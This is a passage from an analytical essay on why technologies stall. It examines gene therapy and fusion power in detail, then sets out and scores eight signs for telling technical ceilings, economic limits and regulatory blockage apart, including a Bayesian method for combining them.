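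Effort could still have fallen without showing up in these figures, which count a safety test on ten people the same as a large trial. Of the trials up to 2004, 84% were in the earliest phases, so companies may have kept starting small trials while refusing to pay for large ones. American researchers also had to satisfy both the FDA and an NIH committee. According to The Scientist, a member of a panel that reviewed this system told Nature that duplicate paperwork was slowing trials that ought to go ahead. Caution therefore caused some delay after 1999, but extra paperwork doesn't explain why a vector reached only 1% of liver cells.

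### China's early approval

In October 2003, when approvals of new trials were at their lowest for seven years, China became the first country to approve a gene therapy for sale. The therapy, Gendicine, is an adenovirus that carries p53, a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying. Doctors inject it into tumours of the head and neck, usually alongside radiotherapy. Chinese regulators accepted evidence that it helped shrink tumours, without waiting for proof that patients lived longer.

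Doctors in China have since given Gendicine to tens of thousands of people, but no Western regulator has approved it. An American company, Introgen, developed a very similar product. In 2008 the FDA refused to accept Introgen's application for review, and the company went bankrupt.

Caution had not stopped other countries from testing the idea, though someone who blames caution could cite that refusal as proof. Edelstein and colleagues counted 113 trials of tumour suppressor genes by January 2004, with p53 the most common. China also had years to run a large trial of whether Gendicine prolonged life, and a positive result would have been hard for other regulators to ignore. Looser approval put a product on sale sooner, but it did not produce a treatment that persuaded doctors elsewhere. Because Gendicine is a single cancer product, its history is weaker evidence about inherited diseases.

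### What changed before the approvals of 2017

In a 2010 Scientific American blog post, *Scientific regress*, John Horgan called gene therapy "a big bust" and listed supersonic airliners and fusion power among the fields that had gone backwards. The European Union approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved three in 2017. *The Era of Gene Therapy* counts 55 approved products by the end of 2024.

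| Treatment | US approval | Condition | How the gene or editing tool gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kymriah | 2017 | Leukaemia | Lentivirus, outside the body |
| Luxturna | 2017 | Inherited blindness | AAV, injected into the eye |
| Zolgensma | 2019 | Spinal muscular atrophy | AAV, injected into a vein |
| Casgevy | 2023 | Sickle cell disease | Electric pulse, outside the body |

None of these treatments uses the adenoviruses or the older retroviruses that dominated gene therapy in the 1990s. Adeno-associated virus, or AAV, is a small virus unrelated to adenovirus. It mostly stays outside the chromosomes, lasts for years in cells that rarely divide and usually provokes a milder immune reaction. The 1995 panel noted that laboratories could not yet make enough of it, but researchers largely solved that problem over the following years. The first good results came from the eye, where a small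 dose reaches the right cells and immune reactions are weak.

Lentiviruses are retroviruses related to HIV. They can enter cells that are not dividing, so they are better at reaching blood stem cells. Researchers also removed the kind of viral control sequences that had switched on LMO2. Even so, 7 of 67 children developed blood cancers in trials of Skysona, a lentiviral treatment for a rare brain disease.

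The two databases show roughly how much practice changed. AAV accounted for about 2% of trials up to January 2004 and almost 10% of those added between then and 2015. The share using older retroviruses fell from 28% to about 13%.

Caution may even have helped a little. James Wilson, who led the team that treated Gelsinger, turned to searching for better forms of AAV after the FDA restricted his work on human trials. His laboratory discovered AAV9, the vector used in Zolgensma. Nobody can say whether Wilson would have done this without the restrictions.

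### Treatments that work but do not sell

In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug that scientists had designed for his mutation in about six months. His disease affects the same ammonia-clearing process as Gelsinger's. Tiny fat particles, rather than a virus, carried the editor to his liver, so the doctors could repeat the dose without the immune reaction that a viral vector can trigger. He could soon eat more protein and needed less medicine, but it will take years to learn how well the effect lasts.

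Delivery is still dangerous when a treatment has to reach the whole body. In 2020 three patients with a rare neuromuscular disease died of liver complications in a trial, according to BioPharma Dive's *The latest developments on the gene therapy frontier*. In 2025 two teenagers died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an AAV treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Muscle makes up so much of the body that patients need over 200 times as much virus per kilogram as the highest dose in Gelsinger's trial. The FDA has since limited Elevidys to patients who can still walk.

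Regulators have also become more flexible. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders described a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments like KJ's, and the agency issued draft guidance in February 2026. Under this route, a developer could win approval with results from a few patients if the treatment corrects the known cause of their disease.

For several treatments the main obstacle is now commercial. The developer of Glybera, the first gene therapy approved in Europe, wanted €1.11 million per patient. Hanna and colleagues report that French assessors found its benefit insufficient and German ones could not quantify it. Glybera's licence lapsed in 2017 after doctors had treated one paying patient. Better treatments have also failed commercially. Zynteglo freed most patients with an inherited anaemia from regular blood transfusions, but its maker withdrew it from Europe in 2021 after failing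 to agree on a price. Pfizer dropped its haemophilia treatment Beqvez in 2025, less than a year after American approval, because few patients or doctors wanted it.

These products have run into an economic limit, part of which Culver foresaw in 1994. He estimated that only about ten children a year in North America were born with DeSilva's disease. Treating them all at the price of Zolgensma, $2.1 million each, would bring in about $21 million a year, which is very little for a company that has to pay for trials and a specialised factory. Some of those costs come from regulation, so the new approval route will help show how much of this limit is social.

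Forecasts made after the technology started working have also been too high. The FDA expected to approve 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year by 2025. ASGCT and Citeline, a professional society and a data company, counted four new gene therapies and two other new cell therapies in 2024.

### The verdict at the end of 1999

Technical problems already explained a long stall in gene therapy better than fear did, though fear was the natural explanation with Gelsinger's death in the news. After nine years of growing budgets, hundreds of patients and very little opposition, the field had not produced a treatment that clearly worked, and it was failing in animals as well. The 1995 report had publicly described all this, and nothing published since had overturned it.

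The best verdict was therefore that gene therapy had hit a technical ceiling, set by the vectors of the time and not by any law of nature. The share of the 1990s stall due to social blockage was close to zero. Tighter rules were likely to slow the next few years somewhat, but relaxing them would mainly have led to more trials of vectors that did not work well enough.

The timing was harder to forecast. French Anderson, who had led the first trial, was still calling genetic treatment "the fourth medical revolution" in Newsweek in January 2000, according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*. The 1995 panel had offered a more useful comparison when it noted that bone marrow and organ transplants took more than twenty years to become accepted treatments. Counting from 1990, the same pace would have made gene therapy an accepted treatment some time after 2010. A sensible forecaster would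 have started with that date and moved it earlier only if AAV or lentiviruses began to cure large animals.

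## Was fusion short of money or short of physics?

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Governments have funded research on fusion power since the 1950s, but nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Many supporters blame a lack of money. In 1976 American officials set out how to have a demonstration plant running in the 1990s, but Congress never provided the funding. If these supporters are right, the obstacle was political, which makes it a social blockage. But perhaps nobody knew how to build a working reactor, in which case a larger budget would have paid for larger experiments without producing electricity.

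### How close experiments have come

The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, so the fuel has to reach more than a hundred million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from the nuclei. Each fusion produces a neutron, which escapes with four-fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which carries the rest and can stay and heat the fuel around it.

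Most experiments hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that some of it burns before it flies apart.

*Gain* is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy put in. An experiment breaks even at a gain of 1. If the helium nuclei produced by fusion keep the plasma hot without outside heating, the plasma has ignited and its gain is infinite. A power plant's plasma doesn't have to ignite, but its gain must be high enough to cover the losses in the plant's heating systems and turbines. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) estimate in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that a plant would probably need a gain of at least 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers.

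Physicists track progress towards ignition with the *triple product*:

triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

The energy confinement time measures how slowly the plasma loses heat. Doubling the density quadruples the heating by helium, because twice as many nuclei each have twice as many others to hit, but it only doubles the heat stored in the plasma. A denser plasma can therefore stay hot while losing heat faster. Temperatures are in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives a formula that puts ignition at a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ for a pure, uniform plasma near 15 keV. Real plasmas need somewhat more.

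| Decade | Best magnetic experiment | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Fraction of ignition value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | ZETA, Britain, 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1/3,300,000 |
| 1960s | T-3, Soviet Union, 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1/150,000 |
| 1970s | Alcator A, United States, 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1/125 |
| 1980s | Alcator C, United States, 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/25 |
| 1990s | TFTR, United States, 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 1/4 |
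| 2000s | LHD, Japan, 2008 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1/58 |
| 2010s | Alcator C-Mod, United States, 2016 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1/40 |
| 2020s | JET, Britain, 2021 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/14 |

*Source: Wurzel and Hsu. The last column uses the ignition value of 3 × 10²¹.*

Between 1969 and 1984 the record rose almost 6,000-fold, doubling about every 14 months. The next doubling took four years, and no magnetic experiment in these tables has beaten the 1995 result. Gain stopped rising at about the same time. JET, a European tokamak in England, reached 0.63 in 1997 and never improved on it, although its last campaigns were aimed at long, steady pulses rather than records.

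A plasma can have a high triple product and still be too cold to ignite. Below about 4.3 keV, the fuel radiates energy faster than the helium produced by fusion can replace it, however dense the plasma is. Alcator C set its record at only 1.5 keV, so it was further from ignition than the table suggests.

### The plan of 1976

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the research work of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had expected a thousand fission reactors by 2000. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five levels of funding and gave a date for a demonstration plant at every level except the lowest.

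| Funding path | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 ($ billion, 1978 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | No total |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | 20.1 |

*Source: ERDA.*

The crash programme of path V cost the most, but among the other three dated paths, the slower ones cost more in total. Path II cost more than path IV because it kept laboratories running, and their staff paid, for twelve more years. Congress could still spend less in any one year by choosing path II over path IV.

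Congress did not follow any of the dated paths for long. Even path II needed annual spending to double between 1977 and 1987 after inflation. *Starpower* (1987), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reports that by 1987 American spending on magnetic fusion was about half its peak of a decade earlier. From the start of the programme to 1990, the country spent about $11 billion on fusion, whereas ERDA's route to a demonstration plant came to $36 billion, both in 1990 prices.

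The cuts to fusion funding were political. Fusion budgets had grown more than tenfold in the 1970s, when Americans worried about pollution and future energy supplies, but in the 1980s the worry faded and the federal deficit grew. The Office of Technology Assessment found that poor technical performance was not the reason for the decline in funding, and that laboratories could not afford to finish or run some machines they had started building.

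### What the chart of the plan can't show

A chart based on the 1976 plan often appears in online arguments about fusion. It shows a rising curve for each funding path, labeled at its end with the date of the demonstration plant, and actual spending below all of them. People share it to argue that fusion would have arrived if Congress had paid for it.

The chart shows that the programme received far less money than its managers asked for. Nobody tested their forecast, so the lack of a reactor today doesn't prove them wrong. But the chart's dates were planners' estimates of what the money would achieve, so it is circular to cite them as evidence that the money would have worked.

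The plan itself stated that the date on path III depended on how the physics and engineering looked at a review in 1979. With good results, the demonstration plant would open in 1995, and with fair ones, in 1998. Under the pessimistic assumptions, an extra experiment would delay it to 2005. If the results were poor, the plan gave no date and called for another review in 1982. All of these outcomes belonged to the same funding path, but the chart shows only 1998.

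Later experience suggests the planners underestimated costs. They budgeted $800 million (about $4 billion in today's money) for an experimental reactor that would reliably produce more electricity than it used. The international tokamak ITER will cost more than €20 billion and won't generate any electricity. Some of that gap comes from having many governments run the project, but that probably doesn't explain the whole fivefold difference.

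The planners also hoped that other designs might overtake the tokamak. Their schedule allowed for a demonstration plant by 2004 based on magnetic mirrors, which trap plasma in a straight tube with stronger fields at the ends. A fusion scientist's 1999 review estimated that, for a working reactor, confinement had to improve about 20-fold in the tokamak and around 100,000-fold in the mirror. Larger budgets might have narrowed the mirror's gap, or they might only have paid for research that showed how large it was.

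Other countries' programmes partly test the claim that American budgets held fusion back. The United States accounted for only about a third of the world's effort in 1976. Europe's JET, Japan's JT-60 and Princeton's TFTR all reached conditions close to breakeven, according to Nuclear News (2002). If American politics had been the main obstacle, Europe, Japan or another country might have built a reactor. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because cheaper oil made fusion less attractive everywhere.

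### The engineer's objection

The best-known criticism of the time came from inside the field. Lawrence Lidsky, assistant director of MIT's fusion centre, had offered suggestions for the 1976 plan. In 1983 he published "The Trouble With Fusion" in MIT's Technology Review. His MIT News obituary, *Retired MIT Professor Lidsky dies; questioned fusion power research*, quotes the reason he gave at the time: "I couldn't get an internal discussion going."

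Lidsky accepted that the physicists might well succeed, but he objected to the power plant they would produce. Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, quotes his conclusion: "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it."

Neutrons carry 80% of the energy released by the fusion reaction. Magnetic fields can't steer them, so they hit the wall around the plasma, where they weaken the metal and make it radioactive. Workers would have to replace damaged parts using remote-controlled equipment, and the plant would earn nothing during the repairs.

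The neutrons also make the machine large. Lidsky reckoned that the plasma chamber needed a radius of about three metres. A blanket up to a metre thick would surround it to absorb the neutrons and make new tritium, followed by a shield of similar thickness and then a metre of magnet. The distance from the centre of the plasma to the outside of the magnets would be about five metres, and all these parts would have to work together. A fission reactor produces the same heat in a much smaller core. Lidsky therefore expected the fusion plant to be expensive and unreliable, and wanted researchers to study fuels that release few neutrons or none.

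Weston Stacey, a fusion researcher at Georgia Tech, answered these points. Better control of the plasma had cut the radius it needed to a metre or less, so the whole ring could be three to four metres in radius. With ordinary stainless steel, the innermost few centimetres would need replacing about once a year, but parts more than half a metre behind the wall would last as long as the plant. He expected new steels and vanadium alloys to do better. Complicated machines could be reliable, as jet airliners were. Lidsky's preferred fuels react so slowly that a plasma at the same pressure would produce 50 to 100 times less power.

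The reply is good on size and strong on fuels, but much of it rests on plasma research from after 1983, and the new alloys were still under development when Stacey wrote. On cost, Stacey concedes much of Lidsky's claim. He expected fusion electricity in the middle of the 21st century to cost about 25% more than coal power, 50% more than power from new fission reactors and twice as much as power from gas, before any tax on carbon. American utilities had stopped ordering fission reactors because even those were too expensive.

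Other fusion scientists noted in Physics Today (1997) that outside reviewers had repeatedly praised the programme. The reviewers praised the quality of the research, which Lidsky had not disputed.

### Why progress slowed after the 1990s

A larger plasma holds its heat longer because the heat has further to travel to reach the wall. With the magnets of the time, the reliable way to improve on JET and TFTR was to build a much bigger machine. ITER's designers project a gain of 10 and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, compared with less than one second in JET.

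No government wanted to pay for such a machine alone. Mikhail Gorbachev suggested a joint project to Ronald Reagan at their first summit in November 1985, and it became ITER. By 1999 engineers had put about 1,500 working years into the design, and review boards in several countries had judged it workable. The partners did not agree on a site until 2005, when they chose one in southern France. They make most of the parts in their own countries, and engineers assembling the machine found defects in some of the largest ones. Under the schedule ITER adopted in 2024, experiments with deuterium and tritium start in 2039, 54 years after the summit.

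In the meantime, little else could break records. Congress cut the budget and TFTR closed in the late 1990s. By 1997 the American programme was spending roughly two-thirds of its money on plasma physics and a third on fusion power, according to *Fusion Research with a Future* in Issues in Science and Technology. Robert Hirsch, who had started work on the 1976 plan, co-wrote the article. He and his colleagues now called the programme's focus a dead end and warned that joining the next stage of ITER would leave almost nothing for other designs.

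Money and physics are hard to separate in this period. Governments took decades to pay for a next step that physicists expected to work, which looks like social blockage, but the step was so expensive only because nobody knew how to do it on a smaller scale.

### Laser fusion had the money

Laser fusion allows a better test, because its American funding came mostly from the nuclear weapons budget. The explosion of a fuel pellet resembles part of what happens in a hydrogen bomb, so the work helps scientists maintain weapons without testing them. This made laser fusion an exempt use, largely protected from cuts to energy research.

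The government had spent about $3.5 billion on the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California by the time it opened in 2009. Its managers expected ignition by 2012, but it took ten years longer. David Hammer, a physicist at Cornell, told National Geographic that the team had treated ignition as an engineering project and kept moving to the next step before it understood the last one.

In November 2013, NIF's laser delivered 1.9 megajoules to a target, which produced 0.017 megajoules of fusion energy. On 5 December 2022, it delivered about 2.0 megajoules and the target produced 3.1, a gain of 1.5. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to pass breakeven, and it met the official definition of ignition for laser fusion, a gain above 1. The input had barely changed in nine years, but the output had risen about 180-fold because researchers had learned how to design the targets and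 shape the laser pulse. In 2013 they already had the expensive machine but lacked that knowledge.

The National Ignition Facility's record gain, the ratio of fusion energy released to laser energy reaching the target, rose to 2.4 in February 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025, when a shot released 8.6 megajoules. A laser power plant would probably need a gain of 100. The record gains leave out the electricity that runs the laser, which is many times the energy that reaches the target.

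NIF is the closest available test of what generous funding does for fusion, and it spent a decade stuck on physics. This doesn't show that magnetic fusion would have stalled too, because the two approaches have different problems.

### Stronger magnets and private companies

In 1986 two physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich discovered a new family of superconductors. Companies spent the following decades learning to make them into tape, mainly hoping to sell it for power cables and other electrical equipment. If the tape is cold enough, it also works in much stronger magnetic fields than older superconductors can.

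Fusion benefits from strong fields out of all proportion:

fusion power density ∝ (plasma pressure ratio)² × (magnetic field)⁴

The pressure ratio is the plasma's pressure divided by the pressure of the magnetic field confining it. Instabilities limit this ratio to a few per cent in most tokamaks. Magnetic pressure rises with the square of the field, so at a fixed ratio the plasma's pressure does too. At the temperatures a reactor would use, fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the square of the plasma's pressure, and therefore with the fourth power of the field. Raising the field from 5 to 9 tesla multiplies that power by 1.8⁴, or about 10.5.

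In 2015 researchers at MIT used the new tape to design a reactor with a ring 3.3 metres in radius, about half the size of ITER's. *MIT Designs Less Expensive Fusion Reactor That Boosts Power Tenfold*, a post by jan_jes, says the smaller size would make the reactor cheaper and quicker to build. Better control of the plasma had already weakened Lidsky's argument about size, and the tape, which was developed mainly for other industries, weakened it further.

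A higher power density, however, strengthens the argument about neutrons. If a plasma produces 10.5 times as much power per cubic metre, a plant with the same output can have about a fifth of the wall area. The same number of neutrons then hits a smaller wall and damages each part of it about five times as fast.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of this work, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. Its plasma is projected to be four times as dense as ITER's and to hold its heat for about a fifth as long, which would give a similar triple product in a far smaller machine. Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC's results for 2027, twelve years before ITER's, but both dates have slipped since their first paper.

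Most other private companies have much further to go. The British company Tokamak Energy reached a triple product of 6.3 × 10¹⁸ with its ST40 tokamak in 2022, about 1/480 of the ignition value. Some are improving quickly. Scientific American's *Can Small Fusion Energy Start-Ups Conquer the Problems That Killed the Giants?* described how the Californian company Tri Alpha, now TAE Technologies, tore down a working machine to reuse its parts in a better one. The company's triple product then rose 57-fold between the results listed for 2017 and 2021. That rise resembles the tokamak's in the 1970s, but it started from a very low base, and the 2021 result was still about 13,000 times too small for ignition.

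By mid-2026 investors had put more than $15 billion into private fusion companies, according to Konvoy, a newsletter for investors, and Microsoft had signed a contract to buy electricity from Helion before 2030. Konvoy also notes that nearly every fusion milestone so far has slipped. In June 2026 the US Department of Energy published a plan to supply these companies with test facilities, materials data and neutron sources. Engineers still need the data and neutron sources to answer the main objection Lidsky raised in 1983.

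### The verdict at the end of 1985

In December 1985, a forecaster had no reason to think that plasma performance had stopped improving. The triple product had increased by a factor of thousands since 1969, and TFTR, JET and JT-60 had all started up within the previous three years.

A power plant would need a plasma heated mainly by its own helium and a wall that could withstand the neutrons of a working reactor. Nobody had yet made such a plasma or tested a wall under those conditions. A few years earlier, the National Academies' *Controlled Nuclear Fusion* had judged that research was close to proving fusion scientifically feasible, but that its engineering, environmental effects and cost remained to be tested, as they still did.

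The lack of a fusion plant in 1985 was therefore due to a technical ceiling, set by what people knew how to build. Even the fastest path in the 1976 plan did not reach a plant until 1990. By the planners' own figures, unlimited funding would not have produced one by 1985, so the blocked share at that date was zero. The budget cuts were a real social blockage, but so far they had only delayed experiments. Their share of the blame could grow later if the experiments succeeded and nobody would pay for the next machine.

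The Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisory panel included both Hirsch and Lidsky, came to a similar view two years later. It thought a prototype commercial reactor was at least three decades away and that it was too early to say whether fusion could compete on cost.

A forecast made in 1985 should have ruled out commercial fusion power before about 2015 on any budget Congress was likely to approve. Restoring the money might have brought the date forward by some years, but it would have done little about the risk Lidsky described, that a reactor would work but no utility would buy it. Beyond 2015, the forecast should have given a very wide range of dates, because technical ceilings often lift after an invention in another field. The discovery at IBM came only weeks later.

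## Which signs available at the time separate the causes?

The verdicts on reactors, Concorde, gene therapy and fusion relied on signs available while each technology was stalling. Eight kinds of sign are worth looking for in any stall, though each can mislead.

### Comparing dates, places and users

The first sign is *when the slowdown began relative to the restriction*. If a rule caused a stall, the slowdown should start after people learned of the rule, and an earlier slowdown needs another explanation. It is best to track the earliest decisions in the chain, such as orders, permit applications or new trials, because finished products lag years behind. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in 1975, but reactors they had already ordered kept opening through the 1980s. An analyst who counted working reactors would have dated the stall after Three Mile Island and probably blamed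 the accident.

Timing can mislead because people act on rules they expect, as the airlines probably did when they cancelled their Concordes before the overland ban. Famous accidents and abuses may also get more blame than they deserve. AI Impacts noted that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that opponents of human challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials withheld syphilis treatment from Black men. It could not tell how much such events changed a technology's course and how much they gave existing opponents a better argument.

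*Differences between jurisdictions* suggest social blockage, while a stall everywhere at once suggests a technical ceiling. The comparison is strongest when one place changes its rules and little else, as Romania did. A uniform stall can still have a social cause. Companies design products for the largest markets, so a ban in one big country may keep a product from being built anywhere. Supporters of supersonic business jets say this happened to those aircraft.

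A restriction probably matters if *exempt uses*, those it doesn't cover, thrive, and probably doesn't if they fail too, as gene therapy did in mice. But exempt users often have unusual needs or budgets. The US Navy kept building reactors for submarines throughout the 1970s, which proves that reactors worked but is little evidence about their cost, since a navy will pay a great deal for a submarine that can stay underwater for months.

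### Measuring progress, limits and costs

Progress can slow because people put in less effort or because each unit of effort achieves less. *Input-adjusted progress*, the improvement per unit of effort, separates the two. Suppose a field's budget halves and its yearly improvement falls from 20% to 10%. Each dollar buys as much improvement as before, so the budget cut is enough to explain the slowdown. If the budget stays the same and improvement still falls to 10%, funding doesn't explain the slowdown and a technical ceiling becomes more likely.

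The yield on effort usually declines as researchers finish the easy work, so a gentle fall means little. Rules can also lower the yield, because engineers who spend their time on paperwork and rework still appear in the accounts as engineers. The result also depends on the measure of progress. Fusion's triple product, for example, measures only the plasma, not the rest of a power plant. It had kept rising while American budgets fell, so fusion looked excellent by this test in 1985.

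*Distance from a stated physical limit* can mean distance from an upper bound on performance, such as the clock speed at which a chip overheats, or from the minimum that makes a technology useful, such as the triple product at which a plasma ignites. A technology stuck just below its upper bound, or well short of its useful minimum, has probably hit a technical ceiling. If it has passed the minimum and is still far below the upper bound, cost or rules are better explanations. The limit should come from a published derivation, because people often call something impossible when they mean they don't know how to do it.

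Most limits apply to one design. Chipmakers, for example, got around the limits of single-core processors by adding more cores. A physical limit can also raise the price of a technology without making it impossible. Concorde could fly despite wave drag, but the drag made every seat expensive.

When a product has become too expensive, *dividing the cost growth by cause* helps to separate an economic limit from social blockage. An analyst estimates how much of the increase came from new rules and how much from wages, materials, interest and bad management. As in the nuclear accounts, the cost of a rule can easily end up under another heading. Causes also multiply, so their shares depend on the method used to divide the increase. Suppose new rules double the work needed to build a plant while wages and prices rise by half. The cost triples, an increase of 200%. The rules alone would have added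 100% of the original cost and the higher prices 50%, and the remaining 50% comes from the two combined. Dividing the increase in logarithms attributes 63% of it to the rules, but another method could attribute anything from 50% to 75%.

### Watching insiders, and waiting for repeal

People who stand to profit from a technology usually know a lot about what is stopping it, so the sign to watch is what they ask for and invest in. Companies that keep applying for permission, as the seed companies did in Europe, probably believe their product would sell. Customers who buy a rival product have usually found an economic limit. Researchers who go back to basic problems have usually reached a technical ceiling.

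Spending is better evidence than speech, because people can complain about regulators without spending any money. Government spending still needs careful interpretation. Britain and France kept building Concorde long after the airlines had lost interest, so the spending reflected what the two governments wanted and revealed very little about demand.

The most direct sign is what happens after the restriction is lifted. If the restriction was the main obstacle, adoption or progress should pick up over the next few years. Otherwise, it should hardly change. A slow recovery doesn't rule out the restriction as the main obstacle, since technologies seldom rebound quickly after a restriction ends. A fast recovery can also mislead, because governments are more willing to lift a restriction once the technology has become safer or quieter, and those improvements might have raised sales anyway.

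### Scoring the six cases

The table applies the eight signs to all six cases, using only what people could have known at the dates of the earlier verdicts. For chips, the date is the end of 2005, when desktop processors had begun to gain cores. For crops, it is the end of 2004, when the EU had resumed approvals. T stands for a technical ceiling, E for an economic limit and S for social blockage. Two letters mean the evidence fitted both causes about equally well.

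| Sign | Clock speeds, 2005 | GM crops in Europe, 2004 | Nuclear power, 1978 | Supersonic airliners, 1973 | Gene therapy, 1999 | Fusion, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing against the restriction | T or E | S | E or S | Unclear | T | T |
| Differences between jurisdictions | T | S | E or S | Not yet observable | T | T |
| Exempt uses | None | S | E or S | E | T | Not yet observable |
| Input-adjusted progress | T | Doesn't apply | E or S | E | T | S |
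| Distance from a stated physical limit | T | E or S | E or S | E | T | T |
| Division of cost growth by cause | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | E or S | E | Not yet observable | Not yet observable |
| What insiders ask for and invest in | T | S | E | E | T | T or S |
| What follows when the restriction is lifted | Doesn't apply | Not yet observable | Not yet observable | Not yet observable | Not yet observable | Not yet observable |

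In 1978 France was still ordering reactors while American utilities were cancelling them, which made a technical ceiling very unlikely. But nobody outside the French programme could check what its reactors cost, so the comparison could not show whether cost or regulation was behind the American cancellations. Laser fusion already had weapons funding in 1985, but the National Ignition Facility, its expensive test, was more than twenty years away. Fusion insiders disagreed, with programme managers wanting larger budgets and Lidsky wanting different fuels.

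Six of the seven signs observable for nuclear power in 1978 did not distinguish an economic limit from social blockage. The signs are much better for identifying a technical ceiling than for separating these two causes, because much of the harm rules do to a technology comes from raising its costs. A forecaster looking at an expensive, heavily regulated technology will probably remain unsure which of the two is holding it back.

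Forecasters could not observe a restriction being lifted in any of the five cases where this sign could have applied. Restrictions are usually lifted decades too late to help with the original forecast. A forecaster can sometimes look instead at a smaller change, such as a waiver, a pilot scheme or a single region that relaxes its rules early.

### Combining the signs

Counting letters in a column treats every sign as equally strong and independent of the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, avoids both mistakes. To compare two causes, it needs the odds between them before looking at the signs and a *likelihood ratio* for each sign, meaning how many times more probable the sign is under one cause than under the other:

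posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × likelihood ratio × …

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between social blockage and a technical ceiling. The product sells well in a neighbouring country that has no restriction, which the forecaster judges three times as likely under social blockage as under a ceiling. Manufacturers are investing in that country instead, which seems twice as likely under social blockage. But military users, who are exempt from the restriction, have also stopped improving the technology, which is only half as likely under social blockage.

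1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. But manufacturers invest where they can sell, so once the forecaster knows about the sales in the neighbouring country, the investment is about equally likely under either cause. Its likelihood ratio should therefore be 1 rather than 2, which lowers the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Forecasters can easily count a fact twice because one fact often shows up under several signs. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, a guide to using Bayes' rule on single historical cases, Fairfield and Charman (2017) insist on judging each piece of evidence in light of the evidence already included. They also recommend using decibels, the logarithmic scale used for loudness. The ratios of 3, 2 and 0.5 then become roughly +5, +3 and −3, which the forecaster can add.

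A likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative explanation the forecaster considers. Fairfield and Charman give the example of suspect A's glove being found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, the rising price of reactors was good evidence for an economic limit when the alternative was a technical ceiling, but poor evidence when the alternative was social blockage.

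The ratios are judgements, because nobody has a large sample of stalls from which to calculate them. If a second forecaster gives the neighbouring country's sales a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the final answer drops from 60% to 43%, and the other cause becomes more likely. Fairfield and Charman concede that such numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", but see their main benefit as showing where people disagree. Here, the two forecasters can stop arguing about regulation in general and look into why the product sells in the neighbouring country.

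### Do past forecasts supply the prior odds?

Ideally, the prior odds would come from a record of how often each cause has stopped a technology. Several studies have checked old forecasts, but they mostly recorded whether a forecast came true, not why it failed.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely to arrive by 2000. Eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale. They judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, although Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90–95% to come true, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Forecasts about computers and communications did far better, at about 80%. Albright attributed this to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in those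 fields in 1967.

The failures in that list had different causes. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were human hibernation for months at a time and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. Nobody knew how to make a person hibernate, but the United States had already blasted out a huge crater with a nuclear bomb in 1962, so something other than a lack of knowledge kept that method out of use. Albright's scale, which ran from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", did not distinguish between these causes.

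Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, or six years either way for a twenty-year forecast. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. Across all subjects, forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on asking experts succeeded 16% of the time.

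Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast, including its method, subject and length, but not why forecasts failed. The study also left out forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", on the grounds that nobody could verify them. A forecaster diagnosing a stall makes that kind of claim. Mullins found that events were as likely to arrive early as late, but this can be falsely reassuring because the calculation needs an arrival date, which only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis had. A forecast about a technology that stalled for good would count as a failure without making the average forecast look more optimistic.

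Kott and Perconti (2018) took the most care to keep politics out of the scoring in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the year 2020 and asked ten senior Army scientists to score them. A technology counted as available if anyone in a developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or was using one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

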